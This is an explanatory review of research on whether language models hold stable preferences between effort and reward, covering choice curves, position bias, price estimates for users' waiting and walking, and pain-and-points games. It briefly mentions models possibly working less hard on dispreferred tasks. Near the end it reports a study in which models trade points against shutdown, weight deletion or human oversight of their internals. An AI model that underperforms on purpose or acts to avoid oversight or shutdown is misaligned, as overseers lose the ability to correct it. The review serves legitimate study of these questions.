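# Do language models have stable preferences between effort and reward? What hypothetical choices measure

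## How effort and reward choices are measured, and what "stable" means

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer requests. Researchers have begun to study these models' choices with methods that psychologists and economists developed for studying people. In studies of effort and reward, an experimenter offers a model two jobs, one longer and better rewarded than the other, and records which it picks. For example, the experimenter might ask whether the model would rather sort 20 items for 10 points or 100 items for 30 points.

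A single answer shows very little about why the model chose it. A model that takes the 20 items may have a disposition to avoid long work. It may instead have calculated that the short job earns more points per item (half a point against three tenths), or it may pick whichever option comes first. Researchers ask many such questions with different numbers, hoping to find out whether the model has a trade-off preference, meaning a disposition to accept more effort when the reward rises far enough and to refuse when it does not. Effort here means the work an option requires, which experimenters describe in words, count in items or measure by the length of the text the model has to produce. Reward means whatever an option offers in return, though the model never receives most of the rewards in this literature.

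Researchers study these preferences partly for practical reasons. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) note that a model with preferences among tasks might steer conversations toward the ones it prefers, or work less hard on the others, and that preferences may also ground claims about the welfare of AI systems. Economists worry about delegating decisions to models, which people now use to advise households on saving and to process the information behind loans. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) observe that no instruction can foresee every trade-off. When the instructions don't cover one, the model's default determines the choice.

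Most of these experiments use a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options and rules out answers such as "neither" or "it depends". In a hypothetical choice, the exchange ends once the model names an option. In an enacted choice, the model must then do the work it picked. Wang and colleagues had each model write its choice on the first line of its response and go straight on to the chosen task. Economists similarly distinguish stated from revealed preferences, but researchers use these terms loosely. Buchanan and Foster use "revealed preference" even though their models only pick between described investments and no money changes hands, while Wang and colleagues reserve the term for choices whose consequences the model faces.

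### The choice curve

Suppose the short job stays at 20 items for 10 points while the experimenter raises the pay for the 100 items step by step, putting each version to the model many times. An invented model accepts the long job 12 per cent of the time when it pays 10 points, 27 per cent at 14, 50 per cent at 18, 73 per cent at 22 and 88 per cent at 26. Plotted against the reward, these shares trace part of an S, steepest in the middle. The usual formula for such an S is the logistic function:

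P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − r₀)))

Here r is the reward for the long job, r₀ is the reward at which the model accepts half the time, and β sets how steeply acceptance rises with reward. For the invented model, r₀ is 18 and β is 0.25. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to refusals. Log-odds are zero at 50 per cent acceptance, positive above it and negative below. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. The five shares become roughly −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so every four extra points of reward add one unit.

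The value r₀ is the indifference point, the reward at which the model chooses the hard and easy options equally often. The *Effort-Based Decision-Making Task* entry in the HED Task Catalog, which describes psychological experiments, defines it the same way for people. In the example, the model reaches this point when the long job offers 8 extra points for 80 extra items, or a tenth of a point per item. The curve also predicts that at 30 points, the reward in the question at the start, the model will take the long job about 95 per cent of the time.

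An indifference point is hard to interpret without the slope, β, which measures how sharply acceptance rises with reward. A model with the same indifference point but a β of 2 would go from 12 per cent acceptance at 17 points to 88 per cent at 19, which is close to a fixed threshold. A model that answers at random accepts half the time at every reward, so its β is near zero. Fitting software may still print a value for the indifference point, r₀, but that value is meaningless.

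Studies of people often estimate the indifference point with fewer questions, since few participants will answer hundreds of near-identical ones. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, offered students 3,000 pesos for a long walk or 1,500 for a short one, then moved the smaller sum up or down after each answer. They took the sum on the sixth question as the indifference point. The method is quick, but one careless early answer can send the search the wrong way. Experimenters working with models can instead ask the same question thirty times.

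### Separating position from preference

Many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between pairs of texts, and order alone decided the choice for 8 to 84 per cent of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several of their 20 models.

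The remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the results on the log-odds scale. Suppose the invented model, offered 20 points for the long job, takes it 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first case and 2 to 3 in the second, so the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which converts to a preference of about 62 per cent. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 0.90, is the position effect, the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts.

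A plain average of the percentages would have given 60 per cent. The difference between the methods hardly matters here, but it grows near the extremes. Shares of 99 and 50 per cent average to about 75, but the log-odds method gives 91, because moving from 98 to 99 per cent is a much larger change in log-odds than moving from 50 to 51. Neither method can reveal the preferences of a model that always takes the first option. Its shares are 100 and 0, which average to 50 per cent whether it has a strong preference or none. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 83 per cent of the time on items where order made no difference, but 63 per cent of the time over all trials, because order had decided most of the items.

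The bias also shifts the measured indifference point when an experimenter uses only one order. With a slope of 0.25 per point of reward, a position effect of 0.90 shifts it by about 3.6 points. The invented model's indifference point would appear to be 14.4 points for the long job if that job always came first, and 21.6 if it always came second.

### Repetitions

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The standard error of an observed share, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n independent trials. At a true rate of 50 per cent, it is about 0.22 with 5 trials and 0.09 with 30. With 5 trials, a model with no preference will give the same answer at least four times in 37.5 per cent of experiments, and readers will tend to interpret that result as a preference. With 30 trials,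 a split of 80 to 20 or wider occurs by chance in about one in 700 experiments. Wang and colleagues ran 30 trials for each pair of task lengths.

More trials help only if the answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are, and as it falls toward zero the model gives its most likely answer every time. Thirty identical replies at temperature zero therefore amount to one observation. Buchanan and Foster make the related point that at this limit the answers show only how the model ranks the options, not how strongly it prefers one to another, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one produce the same answers.

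### Fitted utilities

When an experiment involves dozens of tasks or outcomes, a curve for each pair becomes unwieldy, so researchers instead fit one number per option, its fitted utility, and use the differences between these numbers to reproduce the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their utilities. If a language model prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, each gap is about 1 and the gap between A and C is about 2, so it should prefer A to C about 88 per cent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction with further questions. Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, give each option an average value and a spread. For each comparison, a value is drawn from each option's bell curve, and the option with the higher value wins. The two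 methods usually rank options alike, but a Thurstonian model can also represent judgements of one option being more erratic than judgements of another. Wang and colleagues used Bradley-Terry with an extra term for position, which removes position bias from the utilities, and rescaled the result to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one.

The logistic form follows from how language models choose their output. Before a model produces a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score for every token it knows. Under the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, the log-odds between the tokens "A" and "B" equal the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is identical to a model of choice that economists have used since the 1970s, in which a person picks the option with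 the highest utility after random noise is added. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from choices, but researchers can read the scores directly if the model's internals are open. Buchanan and Foster treat whether these scores count as utilities as a separate question, because the scores exist for any prompt, coherent or not, and only tests of consistency can justify interpreting them as preferences.

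### What "stable" can mean

"Stable" is shorthand for several properties, and a model can have some without the others.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a stable preference requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing; the same question goes to a fresh session | Similar shares each time (test-retest reliability) |
| Option order | Which job comes first | The same preference in both orders |
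| Wording | The description or context, with effort and reward the same (framing) | The same indifference point |
| Answer format | A letter, a sentence, a rating, or an added "equal" option | The same ranking of the options |
| Monotonicity | The reward, upward | Acceptance never falls |
| Transitivity | The pairing, across three or more options | No cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |

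The statistical models above assume some of these properties, so their fits can hide failures. A fitted logistic curve rises smoothly even where the raw shares dip in the middle. Bradley-Terry utilities are numbers on a line, so they can never form a cycle, even when the choices do. Transitivity therefore has to be checked separately, by counting cycles in the choices themselves. Wang and colleagues measure how often a random trio of options forms a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in only a quarter of trios, because just two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

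Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of this family on twelve models, with investments that differed in expected return and risk. Monotonicity and transitivity held almost perfectly. The models did worst when irrelevant features changed. Moving an option to another place in the menu could alter the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. The models ranked options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences varied, which affected their actual choices only near indifference. The invented model behaves the same way. When the long job earns 30 points, the position effect moves acceptance only between 89 and 98 per cent, but at 18 points it moves acceptance between 29 and 71 per cent. This is a problem for effort research because the indifference point is, by definition, where irrelevant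 features distort choices most. Buchanan and Foster's evidence concerns risk, and effort might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect preferences about effort to be more stable.

### Stability and validity

Even a perfect score on all six tests would not show whether the answers measure what the researcher wants to know. A model that always picks the larger reward would give the same answer in every session, order, wording and format. More reward would never lower its acceptance, and its choices would never form a cycle. But it may be treating the question as arithmetic, with the bigger number as the correct answer, or giving the reply that a keen worker would give in its training text. If the same model were told to sort 100 items, it might stop at 40 or do careless work, in which case its stable answers would not have predicted its effort on the actual task.

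Validity here means how closely the answers are linked to behaviour outside the questionnaire, such as which job the model takes when it has to do the work, how much of the job it completes, and how well. Unstable answers limit validity, but stable answers don't guarantee it. By a standard result in the theory of psychological testing, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 can reach a correlation of about 0.7 at most. Researchers therefore have good reason to check stability first, but a paper that reports only consistency has not tested whether the answers predict behaviour.

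### The human precedent

Psychologists faced both problems earlier, when studying people. Clark Hull's "law of less work" of 1943 holds that people choose the less effortful of two options with equal outcomes, and later research measured this aversion to effort. *Worth the 'EEfRT'?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known experiment, the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, in which 61 participants chose repeatedly between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task was 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger, for $1.00. The hard task was 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the non-dominant hand, for between $1.24 and $4.30. Participants were told whether a completed trial had a 12, 50 or 88 per cent chance of paying. They then did the pressing, and the experimenters paid them for two randomly chosen winning trials. People chose the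 hard task more often when a payout was more likely, and those who scored higher on a scale of anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, chose it less often.

Much of the design was meant to rule out other influences. Every participant completed at least 96 per cent of trials, so inability does not explain the refusals, and the analysis included trial number to check for fatigue. Time was harder to rule out, because a hard trial lasted about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15. The session length was fixed, so choosing a hard trial also reduced the chances to earn later. *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* avoids this confound by making every outcome last 20 seconds. Participants chose between a memory task and painful heat on the forearm, and got what they chose straight away. The harder the memory task, the more often they chose the pain. The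 analysis used a logistic curve with one parameter for sensitivity to the difference between the options and another for a general lean toward one of them, similar to the position term in experiments with models.

Psychologists use the term effort discounting for the way a reward loses value as the work needed to earn it grows. One common formula is V = A/(1 + bX), where V is the discounted value, A the reward, X the effort and b the rate of discounting. An indifference point of 18 points for 80 extra items, against 10 points for none, gives a b of 0.01 per item. The formula then predicts an indifference point of 28 points for 180 extra items. No formula is generally accepted for effort, and in the study by Escobar and colleagues the best-fitting equation changed from one session to the next.

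That study also measured how stable people's choices are. Twenty-three students answered the same questions about hypothetical paid walks on three occasions, two weeks apart. Correlations between sessions ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. Overall reliability was 0.62, which the authors class as moderate, but with so few students the plausible range is 0.38 to 0.79. These figures measure whether the students who minded walking most in one session still minded it most in the next. A single model has no such ranking, so a claim that it is "more consistent than people" usually compares two different quantities.

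The price of an hour implied by people's answers can also depend on the procedure. An experimenter can fix an amount of time and ask how much money would make up for it, or fix the amount of money and ask how much time it is worth.

The human evidence is mixed on whether hypothetical choices match real ones, and the most reassuring evidence concerns waiting. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, randomly assigned people in Spain and Nigeria to real or imaginary payments and found that both groups chose between sooner and later money in much the same way. They warn against extending the result to risk or generosity, where real money does change behaviour. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, reaches a similar conclusion for money and food but cites an experiment in which smokers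 discounted real cigarettes more steeply than imaginary ones.

Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) tested effort more directly in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*. They had 91 people choose between money and a mug that they could get by climbing between 45 and 270 stairs. Some choices were entirely hypothetical. Before making the "real" choices, participants had climbed 270 steps on a machine, seen the mug, and been told that they would receive the result of one choice. The overall rate of choosing the mug did not differ detectably between the two conditions, but the effect of effort did. When the climb was still to come, each increase in stairs put people off nearly twice as much in the hypothetical condition as in the real one. When the instructions described the climb as already done, more stairs made people in the real condition keener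 to keep the mug and people in the hypothetical condition slightly less keen. Comparing only average acceptance rates would have missed these differences. Even the real condition was only partly real, as the authors concede, since nobody had to climb the stairs that went with a particular choice.

Some researchers prefer hypothetical effort. In *Heightened effort discounting is a common feature of both apathy and fatigue*, the experimenters told participants in advance that they would not have to carry out their choices, so that tiredness from one trial could not affect the next. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects*, people squeezed a grip device on a random subset of trials and earned money only on those, so they might have to act on any choice but did not become exhausted.

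This reasoning applies only in part to language models. A model does not tire, and one that starts each question in a fresh session carries nothing over from the last, so the main argument for leaving effort hypothetical does not apply. An experimenter can make a model carry out every choice it makes, with some extra computing. Payment is harder to make real. Treadway's participants left with money they could spend, whereas a model offered 30 points receives, at most, a line of text stating that it has 30 points. Having a model carry out its choices can therefore make the work real while the reward stays imaginary, so such an experiment tests what a model does about effort more directly than what it would do for a reward.

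## The price models put on a user's walking, waiting and hunger

In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had six models act as an imaginary user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept some discomfort for money. The user would do the waiting or walking and keep the money, so the answers measure how a model values someone else's effort. They do not show whether a model would avoid work of its own.

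In the waiting scenario, the user has just arrived for a prepaid appointment and can get a partial refund by starting later. They have nothing else to do that day and can sit in a waiting room with snacks. The other scenarios offer the user money to walk to a new location across the city, to wait longer for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or to take an electric shock at a stated percentage of their pain tolerance. The model must answer "Yes" or "No".

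To find a price, Cedro and colleagues fixed the discomfort and offered 100 rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10 per cent larger than the one before. They put every offer to the model five times at temperature 1 and fitted a logistic curve to the 500 answers. They took the price to be the indifference point, the reward at which acceptance reaches 50 per cent. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the answers 2,000 times and refitted the curve each time. The idea for the experiment came from earlier games in which points carried a pain penalty.

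| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 more minutes without food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

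Claude's price for an hour's wait is 55 times Gemini's. Every model except Mixtral puts a higher price on an hour of hunger than on an hour in a waiting room, which makes sense. Cedro and colleagues also point out that a 5 km walk takes about an hour, so the prices for walking and waiting should be similar, and they name GPT-4o as the only exception. But Gemini's walking price is 13 times its waiting price, while GPT-4o's is only about four times. The models also differ in which burdens they price highest. Claude's price is highest for waiting and less than half as high for a painful shock, while Mixtral accepts almost any sum for an hour of hunger and refuses every sum for the shock.

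### Sharp boundaries within one prompt

When the prompt stayed the same, most models behaved as if they had a definite minimum reward. They refused low rewards, accepted high ones, and gave mixed answers only in a narrow range in between. The main exceptions were in the pain scenario, where Gemini answered erratically and Mixtral always refused.

A model can have a sharp boundary between accepting and refusing an offer, yet set it at a strange price. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a 10 km walk. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar problem with choices between money now and more money later. The models looked extremely patient on a standard questionnaire, but a search for the exact switching point found cases where a model took the immediate sum over a later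 one 20 times larger. Near the switching point, a change of $1 could reverse the choice.

Cedro and colleagues also found breaks in the boundary. In at least one scenario, each model tended to refuse or undervalue money that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the experimenters asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People also distrust free money, and an assistant has some reason to be wary of fraud. But suspicion doesn't easily explain such an abrupt break, since a huge payment for a very short wait should seem almost as suspicious as one for no wait.

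Some models also refused rewards at €10, €100 and €1,000 although they accepted slightly smaller sums. DeepSeek did this most clearly for waiting and Llama for hunger. The user has no reason to prefer €9 to €10, so these refusals violate monotonicity, though the fitted curve does not show them. The prompt gives each reward in euros and cents, so the unusual look of a sum with no cents may have contributed.

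### Large shifts between prompts

Cedro and colleagues then tested ten variants of the waiting prompt, all with a 60-minute wait. In one, the user asks for help directly, in the first person. In another, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). The table lists five of the ten.

| Model | Original | First person | Reasoning first | French | Dutch | Chinese |
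|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

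When the prompt is written in the first person, Gemini's price rises sixfold and GPT-4o's falls by more than half. The gap between the highest and lowest model prices shrinks from 55-fold to about sevenfold, so much of the apparent difference between models is specific to one way of phrasing the question. The reported uncertainties don't capture this effect. GPT-4o's two prices differ by €2.83, but their standard deviations are only €0.30 and €0.20. Resampling the answers to one prompt measures how precisely the price is estimated for that prompt and leaves out variation between prompts.

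Reasoning before answering lowered the price for every model, though only slightly for Llama and Claude. It reduced or removed many of the refusals of free money and round sums, but made the boundaries noisier. The choice data don't show whether Mixtral's quick answer (€7.95) or its reasoned one (€0.55) represents the model better, so a researcher who wants a single price must decide between them.

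Language had the largest effect. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, but in Chinese Llama refused every offer up to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues also found, by chance, a case in which adding or removing one space changed Gemini's answer from acceptance to refusal, even at temperature zero.

### When a shift is reasonable

A different price is inconsistent only if the user's situation is the same. The stray space changes nothing for the user, but delaying a medical appointment may do more harm than delaying a haircut. Mixtral's price for a delay was €31.98 at the doctor's and €5.70 at the hairdresser's, and Claude's prices were €7.95 and €6.51. GPT-4o's price was lower for the doctor (€5.82) than for the hairdresser (€6.88), and Llama's was €0.96 for both. A test that rewards unchanging answers would rank Llama first here, even though its price may have stayed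 the same only because it failed to account for a relevant difference.

Gender offers a stricter check. If a model sets different prices for men and women, its price for a user of unstated gender should normally fall between the two. Claude's price for an unspecified user was €11.09, higher than its prices for a woman (€8.87) and a man (€8.57). Gemini's was €0.20, lower than both of its prices with gender stated (€0.30 and €0.76). GPT-4o's also fell outside the range, though the differences are small enough that chance might explain them. Cedro and colleagues observe that mentioning gender at all usually mattered more than which gender the prompt named. Sensitivity to wording can explain this more easily than information about the user can.

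The first-person and translated prompts are harder to classify. In the first-person prompts, the user asking for help is present to make the decision, whereas the original prompt gives the assistant full control. Translating the prompt into Chinese raises Llama's price above €1,000 but roughly halves Claude's. The language may hint at where the user lives and what an hour there is worth, but the cost of living cannot explain why the two prices move in opposite directions.

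Travel studies allow a comparison with people. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) asked GPT-4o to imagine being a driver with a given wage and trip purpose, and to rank 13 routes that differed in travel time, cost and the presence of trucks. Its rankings implied a value of $7.92 per hour saved, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 found for people with the same routes. The value rose with the driver's wage and was higher for business than for leisure trips, both sensible responses. Doubling the wage raised the value by only about 17 per cent, a smaller increase than people show.

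The prices on offer had a much greater effect. For a female graduate in her twenties who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business, the regressions in that study imply a value of about $8 per hour saved with the original routes, and about $43 with routes that cost about seven times as much per hour saved. Yan and colleagues count this effect as a similarity to people, whose valuations also rise with the prices they see. By the same logic, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) predicts that a context associated with pleasure will make models more likely to choose a fancy jar of jam, as it does with shoppers. A model can therefore fail a consistency test because it resembles people. Cedro and colleagues avoided at least one source of this problem by showing the model one offer at a time, with no range of prices for comparison.

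### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Assistants also have to choose between options that differ in several ways at once. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studied this with hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The task involves no effort, but it tests how the prices a model puts on room features change when it knows more about the user. The rooms varied in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night). The researchers paired the 480 possible rooms at random to make 240 questions.

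They analysed the answers with a multinomial logit model. When there are only two rooms to choose from, this model predicts choices from the difference in utility, as Bradley-Terry does, but it calculates each room's utility as a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for its place in the question. Dividing the weight on a feature by the size of the weight on price gives the willingness to pay for that feature. For GPT-4o, with every feature measured in standard deviations, club access had a weight of 3.72 and price a weight of −3.12. One standard deviation of price is about HK$566, and gaining club access is a change of two standard deviations, so the implied value of access is 2 × 566 × 3.72/3.12, or about HK$1,350.

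| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests (2015 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size. Swapping the two rooms in each question raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, although its value for the club rose only from HK$1,349 to HK$1,473. Paraphrasing changed Gemini's values least and Llama's most. The comparison leaves out several smaller models, partly because some picked the first room regardless of its features and others appeared to prefer higher prices.

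The models valued an amenity more when its description was longer. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the explanation of club access, the value the models placed on it fell by about half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. They treat both results as framing effects, which a hotel could exploit. But part of the drop for club access is a response to lost information, because the deleted text mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, which a guest would reasonably pay for.

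Stating the user's preferences had an even stronger effect. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95 per cent of questions. When it described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the model's price weight, which is near zero when the model gives price almost no weight in its choices. Ignoring the price was a fair reading of the prompt, since the company was paying.

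Examples of the user's past choices had a similar effect. After seeing the user choose the more expensive room three times, the models valued club access at 6 to 10 times their original figures. Three choices of the cheaper room generally lowered their valuations and brought the value of club access closer to the human figure. When the user was a business traveller who had made three expensive choices, Gemini favoured higher prices for their own sake, which makes willingness to pay meaningless.

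### The waiting test on newer models

Developers have since replaced all six models that Cedro and colleagues tested. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) repeated the 60-minute waiting test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 3. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the original, so this is not an independent replication. It covers only rewards from $1 to $25 and leaves out walking, hunger, pain and offers of free money. However, it does separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of wording. The researchers told each model which of 193 countries the user was in, and repeated the whole experiment with three versions of the prompt that had the same content.

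Some of the newer models remain highly sensitive to wording. Mistral's average prices by continent were between $9 and $18 with two of the three wordings, but with the third its price reached the $25 ceiling for every country. GPT-5.4 Mini's average price was $8.80 for users in Europe and $4.60 for users in Africa. That $4.20 difference is smaller than the $9.00 standard deviation of the European price across wordings.

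DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came much closer to a stable valuation that takes account of the user. GLM's price averaged $6.30 in Europe, with a standard deviation of $0.80 across the three wordings, and $1.10 in Africa, with almost no variation. Average income explained 84 per cent of the differences between countries in GLM's prices and 82 per cent in DeepSeek's. Both models' prices therefore depended strongly on the user's country and only weakly on the wording. He and colleagues take no position on the ethical question of whether an assistant should accept about a sixth as much for an hour of an African user's time as for a European user's.

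## Games in which points come with a penalty

The waiting and walking tests measure how much weight a model gives to a user's discomfort. They grew out of a game in which the penalty falls on the model itself. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to pick a number from 1 to 3, which would be their score, and to aim for as many points as possible. In the pain version, the model is told that picking 3 also brings momentary pain. In the pleasure version, it is told that picking 2 brings momentary pleasure. The model has to answer with a single digit. The points can't be exchanged for anything and nobody inflicts any pain, so both sides of the choice are hypothetical.

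Keeling and colleagues varied the intensity of the pain or pleasure in two ways. Some prompts gave it as a number from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst pain or greatest pleasure imaginable. Others used one of eight phrases, ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure. Each model answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. As a control, the researchers ran the game with no pain or pleasure, and all nine models picked 3 every time.

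The design comes from research on animals. In an experiment that Keeling and colleagues describe, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave electric shocks to hermit crabs in good and poor shells. On average, the crabs left a poor shell at about 15 volts and a good one at 17.7. A simple reflex would occur at the same voltage in any shell, so the gap suggests that crabs weigh the shock against the quality of the shell.

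Similar reasoning applies to models playing the game. A model that picks 3 at every intensity always puts points ahead of avoiding pain, and one that picks 2 at every intensity does the opposite. If a model picks 3 when the pain is mild and 2 when it is severe, it seems to weigh one against the other. Keeling and colleagues counted a trade-off when most answers switched beyond some intensity. Their switch point, the intensity at which the model picks 3 half the time, is an indifference point with the roles reversed, because the reward stays at one extra point while the pain increases.

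### Which models switched

The table shows what most of each model's answers did as the intensity rose.

| Model | Pain, 1–10 | Pain, in words | Pleasure, 1–10 | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switches between 5 and 6 | Switches at "very intense", but accepts "excruciating" | Switches between 4 and 5, unevenly | Switches at "intense" |
| GPT-4o | Switches between 2 and 3 | Avoids pain throughout | Switches between 4 and 5 | Switches at "intense", but splits at "exhilarating" |
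| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switches between 2 and 3 | Switches at "moderate" | Points throughout | Points throughout |
| GPT-4o mini | Avoids pain throughout | Avoids pain throughout | Takes pleasure throughout | Switches, unevenly, between "very mild" and "intense" |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Points throughout, less often at 9 and 10 | Points throughout | Points throughout, less often at 9 and 10 | Points throughout |
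| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoid pain throughout | Avoid pain throughout | Points throughout | Points throughout |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoids pain throughout | Avoids pain, or refuses to play | Points throughout | Points, then mostly refuses to play |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly avoids pain | Mostly avoids pain | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off, and only Command R+ made one in all four tests. Some switches were sharp. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 in every run at a pain level of 2, in 30 per cent of runs at level 3 and in none at level 4.

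Results on the two scales often differed, however. GPT-4o accepted pain rated 2 out of 10 in all 50 runs, but accepted "extremely mild" pain in only five. Llama 3.1 405B showed the opposite pattern, giving up points in 16 of 50 runs to avoid the worst pain imaginable but never to avoid "excruciating" pain. Command R+ turned down "extremely intense" pain almost every time but accepted "excruciating" pain almost every time. Keeling and colleagues suspect that some models did not recognize the intended order of the phrases.

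They do not count these shifts against their main claim, that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. A model might have that knowledge but use it only when the prompt is worded in certain ways. This is a fair defence of a claim about knowledge, but in making it they concede that the switch points are unstable.

Keeling and colleagues suggest that training explains why some models never switched. Developers train chatbots to be harmless, which could make avoiding pain an absolute rule, and to be helpful, which could make the user's goal of maximising points outrank an offer of pleasure. Claude 3 Opus's refusal to play gives this explanation some support. It objected to encouraging self-harm, even hypothetically, and associated intense pleasure with addictive substances. The researchers add that a model could still represent degrees of pain while a trained rule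 keeps them from affecting its choice.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. In the pain game, Gemma avoided option 3 almost completely, whatever the stated intensity. A simple statistical method could still recover that intensity from the model's internal activity, which is not very surprising because the intensity is in the prompt and the model has to process it. When the experimenters pushed the activity along the direction separating pain prompts from pleasure prompts, the balance between options 2 and 3 shifted.

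Experiments that change a model's internal activity also need a comparison with random changes. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B could press a button for relief or give the user a better answer. It chose relief in 2.7 per cent of trials when the experimenters left its activity alone, 40.9 per cent when they added a "pain" pattern, and 28.4 per cent when they added a random one. Much of the increase may therefore have come from disturbing the model's activity, whatever the pattern.

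Keeling and colleagues concluded that the game's results do not make language models serious candidates for sentience, but do make the question worth further research.

### Replacing pain with costs to an AI system

Pain is an odd penalty for a program with no body, and a model may react to the word alone. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced the pain with five costs that a language model could in principle face:

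- a period with less GPU power, meaning less of the computing hardware it runs on
- a period without its latest capabilities, such as web search
- a period of shutdown
- a period in which a human oversees its internal processes and its answers
- a chance that someone deletes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model

Each penalty came with option 3. A sixth version offered the model free time with option 2. Intensity ran from 0 to 10, usually from none to the longest or worst imaginable, but for deletion it was a probability. The zero level was useful because a model that gives up a point to avoid a shutdown of no length is reacting to the mention of shutdown.

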